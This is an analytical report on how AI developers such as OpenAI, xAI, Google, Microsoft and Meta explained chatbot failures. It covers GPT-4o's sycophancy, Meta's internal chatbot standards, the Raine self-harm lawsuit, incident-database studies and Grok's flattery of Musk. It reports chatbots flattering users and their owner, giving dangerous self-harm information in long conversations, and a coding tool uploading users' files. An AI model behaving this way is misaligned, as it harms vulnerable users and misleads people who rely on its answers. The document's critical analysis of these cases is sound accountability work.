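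Georgetown Law's policy brief *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* cites the same rule, along with the decision to release the update, as evidence against the company. OpenAI and its critics can both be right, because the rule shows both that OpenAI didn't want a flattering model and that it knew a model might flatter people.

OpenAI's remedies of May 2025 fit a sound rule that wasn't enforced. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and conceded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own", but it didn't announce any change to the rule. The versions of its written rules from 12 February, April and 27 October 2025 also open with the same three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The revisions that came up in court concern self-harm.

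### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters described a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal guide covering the chatbots on Meta's platforms Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, Dawn's publication of the Reuters report, the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

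One passage in Meta's chatbot rules said it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Others allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". Global News, which also carried the report, says Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Reuters took this from the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic.

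A chatbot that flirted with a child under these standards would have done something Meta expressly allowed. A contractor who marked the reply as acceptable would have been correct, and a test based on the standards would not have flagged it. Gizmodo notes that the standards described what was allowable and not what was "ideal or even preferable". That qualification is fair, and the standards don't show how often chatbots gave such replies. But if the people training a model don't mark a reply as wrong, the model is less likely to learn to avoid it.

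Meta said that including the passage had been an error, and it removed the parts about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. "Error" could mean that reviewers missed a careless draft, which is possible in a document of that length, or that they read and approved the passage, then regretted it once it became public. A slip is less likely because the drafters had also ruled out describing sexual actions to a child in roleplay, so somebody had evidently thought about where the limit should be. In a letter to the company, U.S. Senator Edward Markey called the passage's inclusion "inexplicable", and calling it an error doesn't explain why three departments approved it.

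The newsletter article *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* adds that, according to Meta, the document did not comply with its broader policies. Meta's explanation treats the bad rule as a violation of a better one. That may be true, but it would mean that Meta had two conflicting policies and that the people training its chatbots were working from the bad one. Those who approved the document, and whoever should have checked it against the broader policies, would still be responsible.

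Leadership may also have influenced the standards indirectly. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* cites Reuters' reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told his team to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious designs seemed "boring". Meta didn't comment on his role. The reporting doesn't show that he knew about the passage, but such an instruction would help explain why reviewers were reluctant to prohibit things.

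Deleting a passage also doesn't retrain a model that learned from people who followed it. Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots, which suggests it didn't think the deletion was enough.

### The dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In October, they amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes three versions of those rules. The quotations are good evidence of what OpenAI wrote, but the lawyers' claims about its motives and the effect on Adam are allegations.

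| Date | OpenAI's rule | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Answer requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| 8 May 2024 | Help users "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety five days before launching GPT-4o |
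| 12 February 2025 | "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", in a section on risky situations | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content |

The family's description of the 2022 rule is broader than its text, which covered requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". That would include a request for help with a suicide attempt, but it might not include a user saying they feel suicidal, so it isn't clear that OpenAI ever required ChatGPT to end conversations of the second kind.

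The 2024 rule was a real change because OpenAI told ChatGPT to keep talking. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that this contradicted the same document's instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm. The two instructions are strictly compatible, since a volunteer on a crisis line can stay on the phone while refusing to help with an attempt. But doing both takes much more judgment than refusing to continue the conversation, and a model could easily learn the first instruction better than the second. Refusing to continue also has a risk, since it may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

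The lawyers give a better example of conflicting rules. They allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. A model that obeyed all of this would have trouble recognizing the requests it was supposed to refuse. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the whole February 2025 version, Mowshowitz warned of "nasty conflicts" between rules of equal rank. By April, OpenAI's instruction was to default to inaction when two platform-level rules conflicted. That's sensible for a request to write malware, but it gives little guidance when the user is in danger and silence could also do harm.

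The family's third claim is partly right. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February revision as a commitment to "customizability, transparency, and intellectual freedom", with guardrails against real harm. According to the complaint, self-harm was no longer on the list of disallowed content, though some copyrighted material still was. But users couldn't override the new rule about imminent harm, because it had platform-level rank. The lawyers also acknowledge that OpenAI kept the statement that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Their one-page summary of the case, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), omits this and says the prohibition was "downgraded" to taking care.

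It's harder to show that any of these revisions affected Adam's conversations. A specification isn't program code, although the lawyers call the February update a "reprogramming". OpenAI trains its models toward the specification, and in the April version the company tells each model to follow the version used in its own training. A rule's publication date therefore matters less than which version OpenAI had used to train the GPT-4o that Adam was talking to.

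According to the family's summary, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. The increase followed the February revision, but his use might also have grown because his condition was getting worse. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT was already giving him dangerous information by January, before the revision.

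Some of their evidence suggests that GPT-4o was breaking a sound enough rule. They cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o responded acceptably to every request for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but its success rate fell to 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The longer tests may have been deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often GPT-4o failed ordinary users. But the same model took both kinds of test, so a change in the written rules can't explain the difference.

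OpenAI had given a similar explanation on the day the family sued, writing that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. If that's what happened, the main failure was in training and testing, and the managers who released GPT-4o without testing long conversations are more to blame than the people who wrote the Model Spec. If the instruction to keep talking also made the conversations longer, both groups would share the blame.

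### OpenAI's "misuse" defense

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the lawsuit by pointing to a different set of written rules, its terms of use. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's argument that, to the extent any "cause" can be identified, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company cited terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for suicide or self-harm.

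The wording is harsh, but it's how lawyers write. A defendant usually raises every defense that might apply, because it can lose the ones it leaves out. OpenAI also says that the family quoted the chats selectively. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check whether they change how the quoted passages look.

Even so, the terms of use cover what customers may do, not how the model should respond, so a user can break them and still receive an answer that the Model Spec forbids. The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's reply is also hard to defend. Since 2022, OpenAI had been writing instructions for this situation, including which phrases of sympathy ChatGPT should use with people in distress. It may not have foreseen how long Adam's conversations would become, but it had foreseen that people would talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

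By November 2026, no court had publicly ruled on who was right. On 3 February 2026, a judge issued a procedural order combining the case with 11 others for joint handling, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to the group. In another procedural step that August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

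A newer lawsuit challenges the ranking of OpenAI's rules more directly. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after GPT-4o allegedly helped her stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' argument that OpenAI barred users from overriding its rule on copyrighted text but ranked its guidance on medical advice lower. That would put much of the responsibility on whoever set the ranks. However, the family also alleges that ChatGPT urged her to hide the plan from her doctors, which even a low-ranking rule about medical advice seems unlikely to permit.

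OpenAI's public response again focused on the model. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* quotes the company calling the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and reports its position that the model involved is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognizing urgent situations. Replacing the model is a relevant remedy if it failed to follow the guidance, but the next model would have the same problem if the guidance itself was too weak.

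### Why a breach is easier to report

A company that reports a breach of policy can present its leaders' judgment as sound and promise an engineering fix. If it reports a fault in the policy itself, it has to explain why the people who approved the rule thought it was acceptable. A faulty policy can also hurt the company in court. The Raines' lawyers write in their summary that OpenAI's rule changes move their case "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

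Sometimes the preference is innocent, because engineers usually investigate an incident first and look for faults in the things they work on. Companies may also worry that publishing their rules gives opponents material for a lawsuit. The Raines' lawyers could compare OpenAI's rules line by line because OpenAI publishes dated versions, whereas Meta's standards became public only because Reuters obtained them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its rules, and it would be bad if the lawsuits persuaded developers to keep theirs secret.

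To tell whether a rule was broken or the rule itself was bad, outsiders would need the text of the rule in force at the time and the version the developer used to train the model. xAI provided neither in May 2025, when it said that an edit to Grok's prompt had violated its policies. Approval records would show who accepted the rule (job titles would be enough), what objections they heard and whether they had time to consider them.

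The developer could then rerun the conversation on the same model and have independent reviewers compare the replies with the rule. If the replies break it, training or testing failed. If they comply and are still harmful, the rule is at fault. If experienced reviewers disagree about whether a reply complies, the rule was probably also too unclear for the people training the model.

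## What studies of company responses have found

Tay, MechaHitler and the flattering version of GPT-4o drew worldwide attention, and their makers published explanations. Most AI incidents get much less attention and explanation. Researchers have tallied company responses across hundreds of incidents, and a few have run experiments on how audiences react.

### Five official responses

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harms involving AI. Its founders modeled it on aviation databases, which help the whole industry learn from each accident. They hoped developers would add their own accounts of what had gone wrong, and in 2023 the editors began tagging some reports as responses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Only 48 of the incidents had any report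 tagged as a response.

Even that figure is too high. The editors had defined a response as an official public acknowledgment from an organization allegedly responsible for the system. When Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports, they found just five official, proactive responses. Many of the other reports described actions by victims, parents or lawmakers.

The paper gives the total number of tagged reports as 163 in most places and 64 in one. The larger number is probably correct because it matches the paper's percentages. It is 3.4 percent of 4,743, and if five of the 163 reports were official responses, 97 percent were not, which is the share the paper states. With a total of 64, that share would be 92 percent.

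The official responses included Microsoft's post about Tay, a statement from Google about Gemini's pictures, and a security company's "Field Incident Report" after its robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. Richards and colleagues complain that the companies promised to learn but "communicated nothing about what was being learnt". That seems a fair criticism of the Google statement they discuss, a short message on X, but Raghavan's later post did explain what had gone wrong. They make a better point about Microsoft, whose post called Twitter "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users, which makes it sound as if nobody had to decide on the launch.

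Companies more often responded indirectly, through a quote to a reporter or an answer to a regulator, and Richards and colleagues write that these replies often blamed a third party or the user. After critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles by invented authors, the magazine's publisher said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that people wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues don't say how many of the indirect replies shifted blame, so "often" is an impression from careful reading rather than a measured rate.

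The count of five also doesn't measure how many explanations companies have published, because the database depends on press coverage, almost all of it in English, and on volunteers who submit what they find. A handful of volunteers have submitted hundreds of reports each. One told the researchers about stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. A company's own post is included only if somebody submits it. Google's May 2024 explanation of AI Overviews seems to qualify as an official response, but the paper doesn't describe it.

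Press coverage also complicates one of the paper's more surprising findings, that responses were no more likely when the responsible company was known. Incidents in which one organization had both built and run the system made up 45 percent of the total but only 33 percent of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system made up 9.4 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with tagged responses. But most of the tags recorded other people's reactions, so these figures mainly show which incidents upset the public and are weak evidence about which companies stayed silent.

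The researchers also suspect that companies take harm to an organization more seriously than harm to ordinary users. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of harming an organization, but responded to the harm to Tay's users with only a blog post. The researchers rightly call this evidence tentative, because the two incidents happened years apart and differed in many other ways.

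### Statements, remedies and reforms

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied 1,060 incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC repository, and found far more communication. Those responsible had made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51 percent. The count included denials, justifications and apologies, whether or not the company spoke first. The two studies are compatible if companies usually comment when reporters ask but seldom publish an account unprompted.

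Fifteen percent of the incidents led to any remedy, and 28 percent to any reform. Both categories are broad. Remedy, for example, includes fines, criminal charges and dismissals, which followed 114 incidents and mostly came from regulators. The people harmed received compensation in 65 incidents, about 6 percent.

Reform includes changes to a system's design (112 incidents), changes to laws or company policies (79) and permanent withdrawal of a product or feature (47). Even if these never overlapped, they would cover only 22 percent of incidents, so the figure of 28 percent must also include product recalls and the removal of harmful content, which is useful but not what most people would call reform. The paper's table lists both under reform, but its text discusses them under remedy.

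Xiao and colleagues found that AI companies made statements in 46 percent of incidents and changed a system's design in 10 percent. They conclude that companies are more likely to manage perceptions than to correct the problem. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because statements are always public, and a company can retrain a model without any reporter noticing. They acknowledge that they may have missed internal changes.

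The study also doesn't show how often companies blame someone else, because Xiao and colleagues give no separate totals for apologies, denials and attempts to shift blame. When an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline acknowledged the problem and promised to update the system. When a crash led to a lawsuit over Tesla's driving software, Tesla released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Xiao and colleagues put both responses in the same category.

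The researchers developed their categories by reading a sample of 200 incidents. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to apply the categories to the whole collection. From each incident's summary and linked articles, the model produced a list of who had done what and labeled the kinds of action. To check these labels, three people labeled 200 incidents by hand. The model's labels were 87 percent accurate for the actions and 79 percent accurate for who had taken them. The human coders agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the actions and 90 percent of the time on who had taken them.

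This is accurate enough to show that statements are much more common than compensation. The smaller figures are less reliable. If the model wrongly labeled 3 percent of the roughly 1,000 incidents without compensation as having it, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases the study found would be false. The split between companies and other parties also depends on the less accurate set of labels.

### What companies tell investors

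Companies whose shares trade in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with AI incidents to check whether a company had warned investors about a type of harm. It did not examine whether the company later explained that harm honestly.

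The researchers began with 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after the incident. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, its labels closely matched a human coder's.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
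|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterward | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk before or afterward.

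The law explains much of this pattern, because companies have to disclose only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues do not call the omissions violations. Disclosure has also improved, with the share of incidents in the "never" category falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

Companies rarely acknowledged that a risk had become real. They reported the incident in 33 cases, or 1.7 percent. When they had already disclosed the risk, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without mentioning that one of these risks had already caused an incident.

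These filings could help test claims that nobody saw a problem coming. If a company has warned its investors about a type of harm, it can't easily call that harm unforeseeable. But the warning may not show much foresight. When the researchers checked a sample of matches, almost half of the valid ones were based on a general sentence about the company's AI overall.

The study also leaves out private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and X file no such reports, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Like the other two studies, this one relies on incidents that reached the press.

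### Apologies, excuses and denials

Companies choose their words partly to protect their image. Sera Choi, then a doctoral student at Colorado State University, ran two experiments on whether that choice affects what people think of a company. Both concerned a fictitious company whose AI hiring tool favored men. The earlier experiment won a prize in 2023, and PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes its results. Choi's dissertation, *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (2024), reports the later one.

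| | Prize-winning paper | Dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | PR Daily gives no number | 532 people living in the United States |
| Denial | There was no problem | The company had never used the tool to evaluate candidates |
| Excuse | The bias did not reflect the company's views | The results did not match the company's values, and it had not meant to discriminate |
| Apology | The company was sorry and promised changes | The company admitted the problem and promised a solution |
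| Result | Apology and excuse did not differ significantly, and denial did worst | Apology did better than excuse and denial |

In the dissertation, Choi recruited 656 people online and excluded 124 who failed attention checks. The rest read about the company, called Hexxa, and rated it. They then read about the biased tool and one of nine versions of Hexxa's response, and rated the company again. Each version combined one of the three responses with one of three levels of what Choi calls ethics of care, meaning language that shows concern for the people affected. Participants rated Hexxa's reputation, their relationship with it (such as whether they trusted it) and their willingness to recommend it.

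The results differ less than they appear to in the table. In the dissertation's abstract, Choi reports that apology improved reputation and relationships more than the other responses, but also that the direct effects of the response were "often non-significant". The earlier paper reports no significant difference between apology and excuse, but the two may still differ in effectiveness, because a small experiment can easily miss a modest difference.

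The dissertation could also have missed a small effect. Choi calculated that 486 participants would be enough to detect one (*f* = 0.1) across nine groups, but the standard calculation gives about 1,500.

The experiments may also have measured different things. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Ragan Research Award* page, the prize-winning paper focused on reputation and people's willingness to support the company. The dissertation's relationship ratings included trust, and apology may do more for trust. Small differences in wording could also matter. In both experiments, the excuse more or less conceded that the tool was biased, and Choi told PR Daily that acknowledging the problem might be what counts, so an excuse that concedes less might do worse. The experiments also confirm each other less strongly than two independent studies could, because the same researcher used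 nearly the same scenario in both.

The care language helped all three responses, but it's hard to tell why. The strongest version combined concern for the people affected with a plan to prevent future problems, and participants may have liked either or both. A company that copied only the sympathetic wording might therefore see less benefit.

Neither experiment tested what happens when a company blames someone else, as xAI did with an employee and Microsoft did with users. Hexxa's excuse was that it hadn't meant to discriminate, and it didn't blame anyone else. In the theory of crisis communication that Choi uses, blaming someone else counts as a form of denial, so it might work badly. But people may react differently to a company that admits the harm and blames an outsider than to one that claims nothing happened. They may sympathize with the company that blames an outsider if they see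 it as a victim.

The dissertation also tested denial under unusually hard conditions. Before continuing, participants had to answer a question about whether the news post mentioned the tool's bias, so Hexxa's denial contradicted what they had just read. PR Daily, however, quotes Choi's earlier paper as saying that denial might suit a company facing a false accusation.

### Whom people blame

People may still hold a company responsible even if its explanation improves its reputation. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* held developers responsible, which gives some reason to doubt that "the algorithm did it" works well as a defense. But they judged invented cases and didn't read a company's defense of itself.

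News reports are a rougher guide to whom people blame in real cases. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. Earlier research on automated driving, including Elish's, had found that people tend to blame the driver, but some journalists blamed the manufacturer when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. One noted that this was the third such crash and asked why Tesla could sell a system it admitted was unfinished. That reaction is sensible, because careless driving becomes a less convincing explanation when similar cars keep hitting similar obstacles. But this is only one quoted article, and journalists don't necessarily blame the same people as their readers do.

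Richards and colleagues note that public debate about deepfakes, by contrast, largely overlooked the social media companies, whose services let people share the images without revealing who made them. When students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated reportedly AI-generated nude images of female classmates, parents demanded more from the school, even though the incident took place outside school during the summer. Lawmakers wanted to punish whoever made and shared such images. People seem to direct their demands at whoever they can identify and reach, which gives a company with a hidden role in an incident a good reason to stay quiet.

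### Persuasive explanations and true ones

None of these researchers tested whether a company's explanation was true. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher may well have received the assurance it described, and Tesla's logs may have shown a real mistake by the driver. How often companies blamed others or apologized therefore doesn't show whether their accounts were honest or complete.

Experiments like Choi's can't settle this either, because people can find an incomplete explanation persuasive or an accurate denial annoying. To study accuracy, researchers would need incidents in which court records, system logs or outside investigations later established what happened. They could then compare that evidence with the company's first statement, ideally without knowing which company made it. There may be too few such incidents to calculate reliable percentages, and those that reach court are unlikely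 to be typical.

An experiment could test how trust changes when a company's explanation is discredited. Researchers could tell participants that a single employee caused a failure, measure their trust, then show them evidence that managers had ignored warnings and measure it again. In the dissertation, Choi measured people's opinions once after the company responded, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. But Anthropic took more than a month to withdraw its claim about what Claude had believed.

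## How the four companies compare

xAI, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each been candid on some occasions and evasive on others, so a comparison has to start with individual statements. The table applies the five test questions to the main ones.

| Statement | Checkable cause? | Decisions disclosed? | Own rules judged? | Remedy matches? | Later evidence agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, hidden criticism of Musk, February 2025 | Yes: confirmed the line's wording | Partly: a new employee and a missed review | No: said the system was working | Partly: removed the line | Mixed: another unapproved edit in May |
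| xAI, South Africa posts, May 2025 | Partly: gave the time of the edit, not its text | No: no role, motive or method | No: cited policies without quoting them | Mostly: more review, public prompts | Mostly: the output looked scripted |
| xAI, MechaHitler, July 2025 | Yes: printed the instructions | No: not who wrote them or what tests it ran | Partly: faulted three lines, not the aim behind them | Partly: blamed code, but Musk promised a new model | Mixed: one hateful reply came before the update |
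| Musk and X, edited photographs, January 2026 | No: mentioned "hacking" without an example | No: pointed to users' requests | No: said Grok refused anything illegal | No: warned users, then changed the product | No: plain requests had worked |
| OpenAI, flattery, 29 April 2025 | Partly: "short-term feedback" | No: left out the launch | Partly: cited its principles | Partly: also offered a choice of personalities | Partly: OpenAI soon gave more causes |
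| OpenAI, flattery, 2 May 2025 | Partly: named a reward but not its weight | Mostly: launched despite testers' doubts | Yes: sound rule, no test for it | Yes: new tests that can stop a launch | Mostly: but the previous version also flattered users |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, August 2026 | Mostly: outsiders read many transcripts | Partly: not who restarted the tests | Partly: changed its rules on alerts | Yes: monitoring and clearer authority | Mixed: METR disputed the agents' motive |
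| Google, Gemini pictures, February 2024 | Partly: clear about variety, vague about caution | Partly: the aim, not the testing | Yes: defended the aim, faulted the execution | Partly: Pichai promised much more to staff | Mostly: reworded requests fit the pictures |
| Google, AI Overviews, May 2024 | Yes: identified the type of source | Little: described tests, not the launch decision | Partly: counted breaches of policy, not errors | Yes: restricted satire and forums | Unclear: no published accuracy figures |
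| Microsoft, Tay, March 2016 | Partly: an "attack", but not the trick | Partly: admitted an oversight | Not discussed | Yes: kept Tay offline | Mostly: users did exploit it, by simple means |
| Microsoft, Bing, February 2023 | Yes: chats of 15 or more questions | Little: hadn't foreseen "social entertainment" | Not discussed | Yes: shorter chats | Mixed: an apparent warning from India |
| Microsoft, Ottawa article, August 2023 | No: "human error" | No: nothing about workload | Not discussed | Unclear: no specific change | None either way |

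All four companies did worst at disclosing decisions. OpenAI's statement of 2 May 2025 did this best, but even it didn't give the role of anyone who approved the launch. The people companies described were usually junior, such as xAI's new employee, OpenAI's on-call staff and the reviewer implied by Microsoft's "human error". OpenAI's August 2026 report is a partial exception. It mentions the leaders responsible for incident response, but only to explain what they hadn't understood.

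A company can explain a failure in technical detail without disclosing who made the decisions behind it. In July 2025, xAI published the instructions that it blamed for MechaHitler but didn't say who had written them. Peter Lee's post about Tay gave much less detail about how people had exploited the chatbot, but he accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for failing to foresee the attack.

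Microsoft became less candid between Tay and the Ottawa article. OpenAI has twice published a thin statement and then a much better one. Its first account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, left out several weeks of warnings. Google explained clearly what it had been trying to do but disclosed little about how it decided that a product was ready. xAI's record is the most uneven. It confirmed an embarrassing line within days in February 2025, but less than a year later Musk blamed users for pictures that its own model had made.

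### Who spoke, and how soon

Google published its explanation of Gemini's pictures under a senior executive's name, and Microsoft did the same for Tay. Prabhakar Raghavan was an appropriate person to answer for Gemini. Google's *The AI opportunity*, a note about a later reorganization, suggests that the Gemini app team belonged to the part of the company he ran. He didn't blame his staff, although others did. Fortune reported in February 2024 that critics had singled out Jack Krawczyk, the product lead, and that Musk called him a "nut" who was "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist". Krawczyk had made his X account private the day before. The attacks on him show why a company might give job roles instead of names in its explanation, and why those roles should include senior ones.

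xAI has had no regular spokesperson. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, answered in February 2025 in posts of his own, the company's account spoke in May, and Musk did much of the talking in January 2026. In May and January, reporters also quoted Grok, which was always available when xAI wasn't.

Several people spoke for OpenAI during the week of the GPT-4o rollback. Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system prompt. Georgetown Law also quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, who told users on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback. Her explanation was much closer to the one OpenAI settled on. Informal answers like these are often the first information available, but readers couldn't tell which employee was right.

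Lee's post appeared two days after Tay's launch. Raghavan's came the day after Google paused the picture feature, which had been available for three weeks. xAI took less than two days to respond in May 2025 and between three and four days in July. OpenAI published its first statement on GPT-4o four days after finishing the rollout and the longer one after a week. It acknowledged the Hugging Face breach a day after linking the breach to its own agents and published the full report five weeks later.

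The slower statements were often more detailed, but lack of time doesn't explain everything companies left out. In May 2025, xAI withheld the text of the edit, which must have been one of the first things its engineers found.

Few of these companies corrected themselves openly. OpenAI called its first statement on GPT-4o "initial details" and later added much more, but it didn't point out that its two accounts of the thumbs ratings were hard to reconcile. Sundar Pichai was blunter about Gemini than Raghavan had been, but only in a memo to employees. Semafor and The Verge published the memo in full, according to 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini's 'unacceptable' errors and 'at scale' fixes*. Anthropic, which isn't one of the four, set a better example in September 2026 when it withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed.

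### xAI's published prompts and new review

Of the promises xAI made in May 2025, the publication of Grok's prompts is the easiest for outsiders to check.

xAI did publish the prompts, and this put it ahead of two of its main competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, recorded the promise in July. In its November edition, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, and found that OpenAI and Google published no prompts for their leading systems. OpenAI may even send GPT-5 instructions that outside programmers can't see. When Willison asked the model for the date through OpenAI's interface for programmers, without supplying any instructions of his own, it answered correctly. A model can't learn today's date from its training,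 so something must have told it.

But the published record wasn't complete, since it had never included one of the lines that xAI blamed for MechaHitler.

The prompts xAI published on GitHub were probably out of date at times, too. A copy of the page from late October 2025 shows the last change on 2 September. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the most recent change as six months old. xAI may have left the prompts alone for half a year or started publishing them somewhere else, but these explanations seem less likely because it had revised the prompts three times in ten days in July 2025.

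By October, people had left 46 open issues (reports or questions) and 25 proposed edits on xAI's prompts. SourcePulse labels the project "Inactive" for how quickly its owners respond, but the label is automatic and doesn't prove that nobody at xAI read the comments.

Publication was most useful in mid-July 2025, when xAI posted its fix for Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's opinions, because readers could see both what had gone wrong and what xAI had done about it. Willison documented at the time that the fix included the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

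The same month, though, users found that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, seemed to refuse to show its system prompt. Babuschkin had once written in a since-deleted post, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." Willison first treated the refusal as a retreat from openness, then added that a display bug might explain it, so it is poor evidence of a change in policy.

It's harder to tell whether the new review of prompt changes worked. xAI didn't blame an unauthorized prompt change for MechaHitler, the edited photographs or a later burst of flattery aimed at Musk, so the review may have prevented such changes, as xAI intended. But xAI hasn't described the new checks in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they also covered code updates like the one in July.

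In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk would be "a better movie star than Tom Cruise" and ranked him above Jesus Christ morally. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI then seemed to be deleting the worst replies. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok. Engadget points out that the questions looked straightforward and that he didn't explain what was adversarial about them. Leading questions can get a chatbot to make silly comparisons, and some users were no doubt trying to do that. It would still be odd for manipulation alone to produce so much praise for the company's owner. Grok had already been consulting his opinions in July, and xAI's fix evidently hadn't made it neutral about him.

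In July 2026, xAI offered a strong remedy with hardly any explanation. Users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the entire folder they ran it in to xAI's servers, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, writes that Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data, and that the company disabled the feature and released the tool's code. Programmers could then inspect the code, but they couldn't learn from it who had asked for the uploads, and Willison hadn't seen an official explanation of why the tool made them. This was a privacy failure rather than a chatbot saying something it shouldn't, but xAI again disclosed the text of its software more readily than the decisions behind it.

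### OpenAI's promise to block launches

OpenAI made more specific promises after the GPT-4o episode than xAI had made in May. It said it would formally treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, based on testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". That reverses the reasoning behind the April release. OpenAI also promised sycophancy tests, an optional trial phase for some updates, and a list of known limitations with each update, however small.

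In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) examined the documents that four developers publish about their models, including the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's public report on that model's safety testing. They found that OpenAI's documents discussed sycophancy, emotional dependency and whether the model notices signs of mental illness. This suggests that OpenAI was acting on its promise within months.

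A company can discuss a problem in a technical document without controlling it. According to the same study, xAI's documents also covered sycophancy, yet Grok was comparing Musk favorably with Jesus that November. Sycophancy usually means flattering the user, so xAI may not have tested for flattery of its owner. To judge OpenAI's tests, outsiders would need to know what score counts as failure and who can overrule that result.

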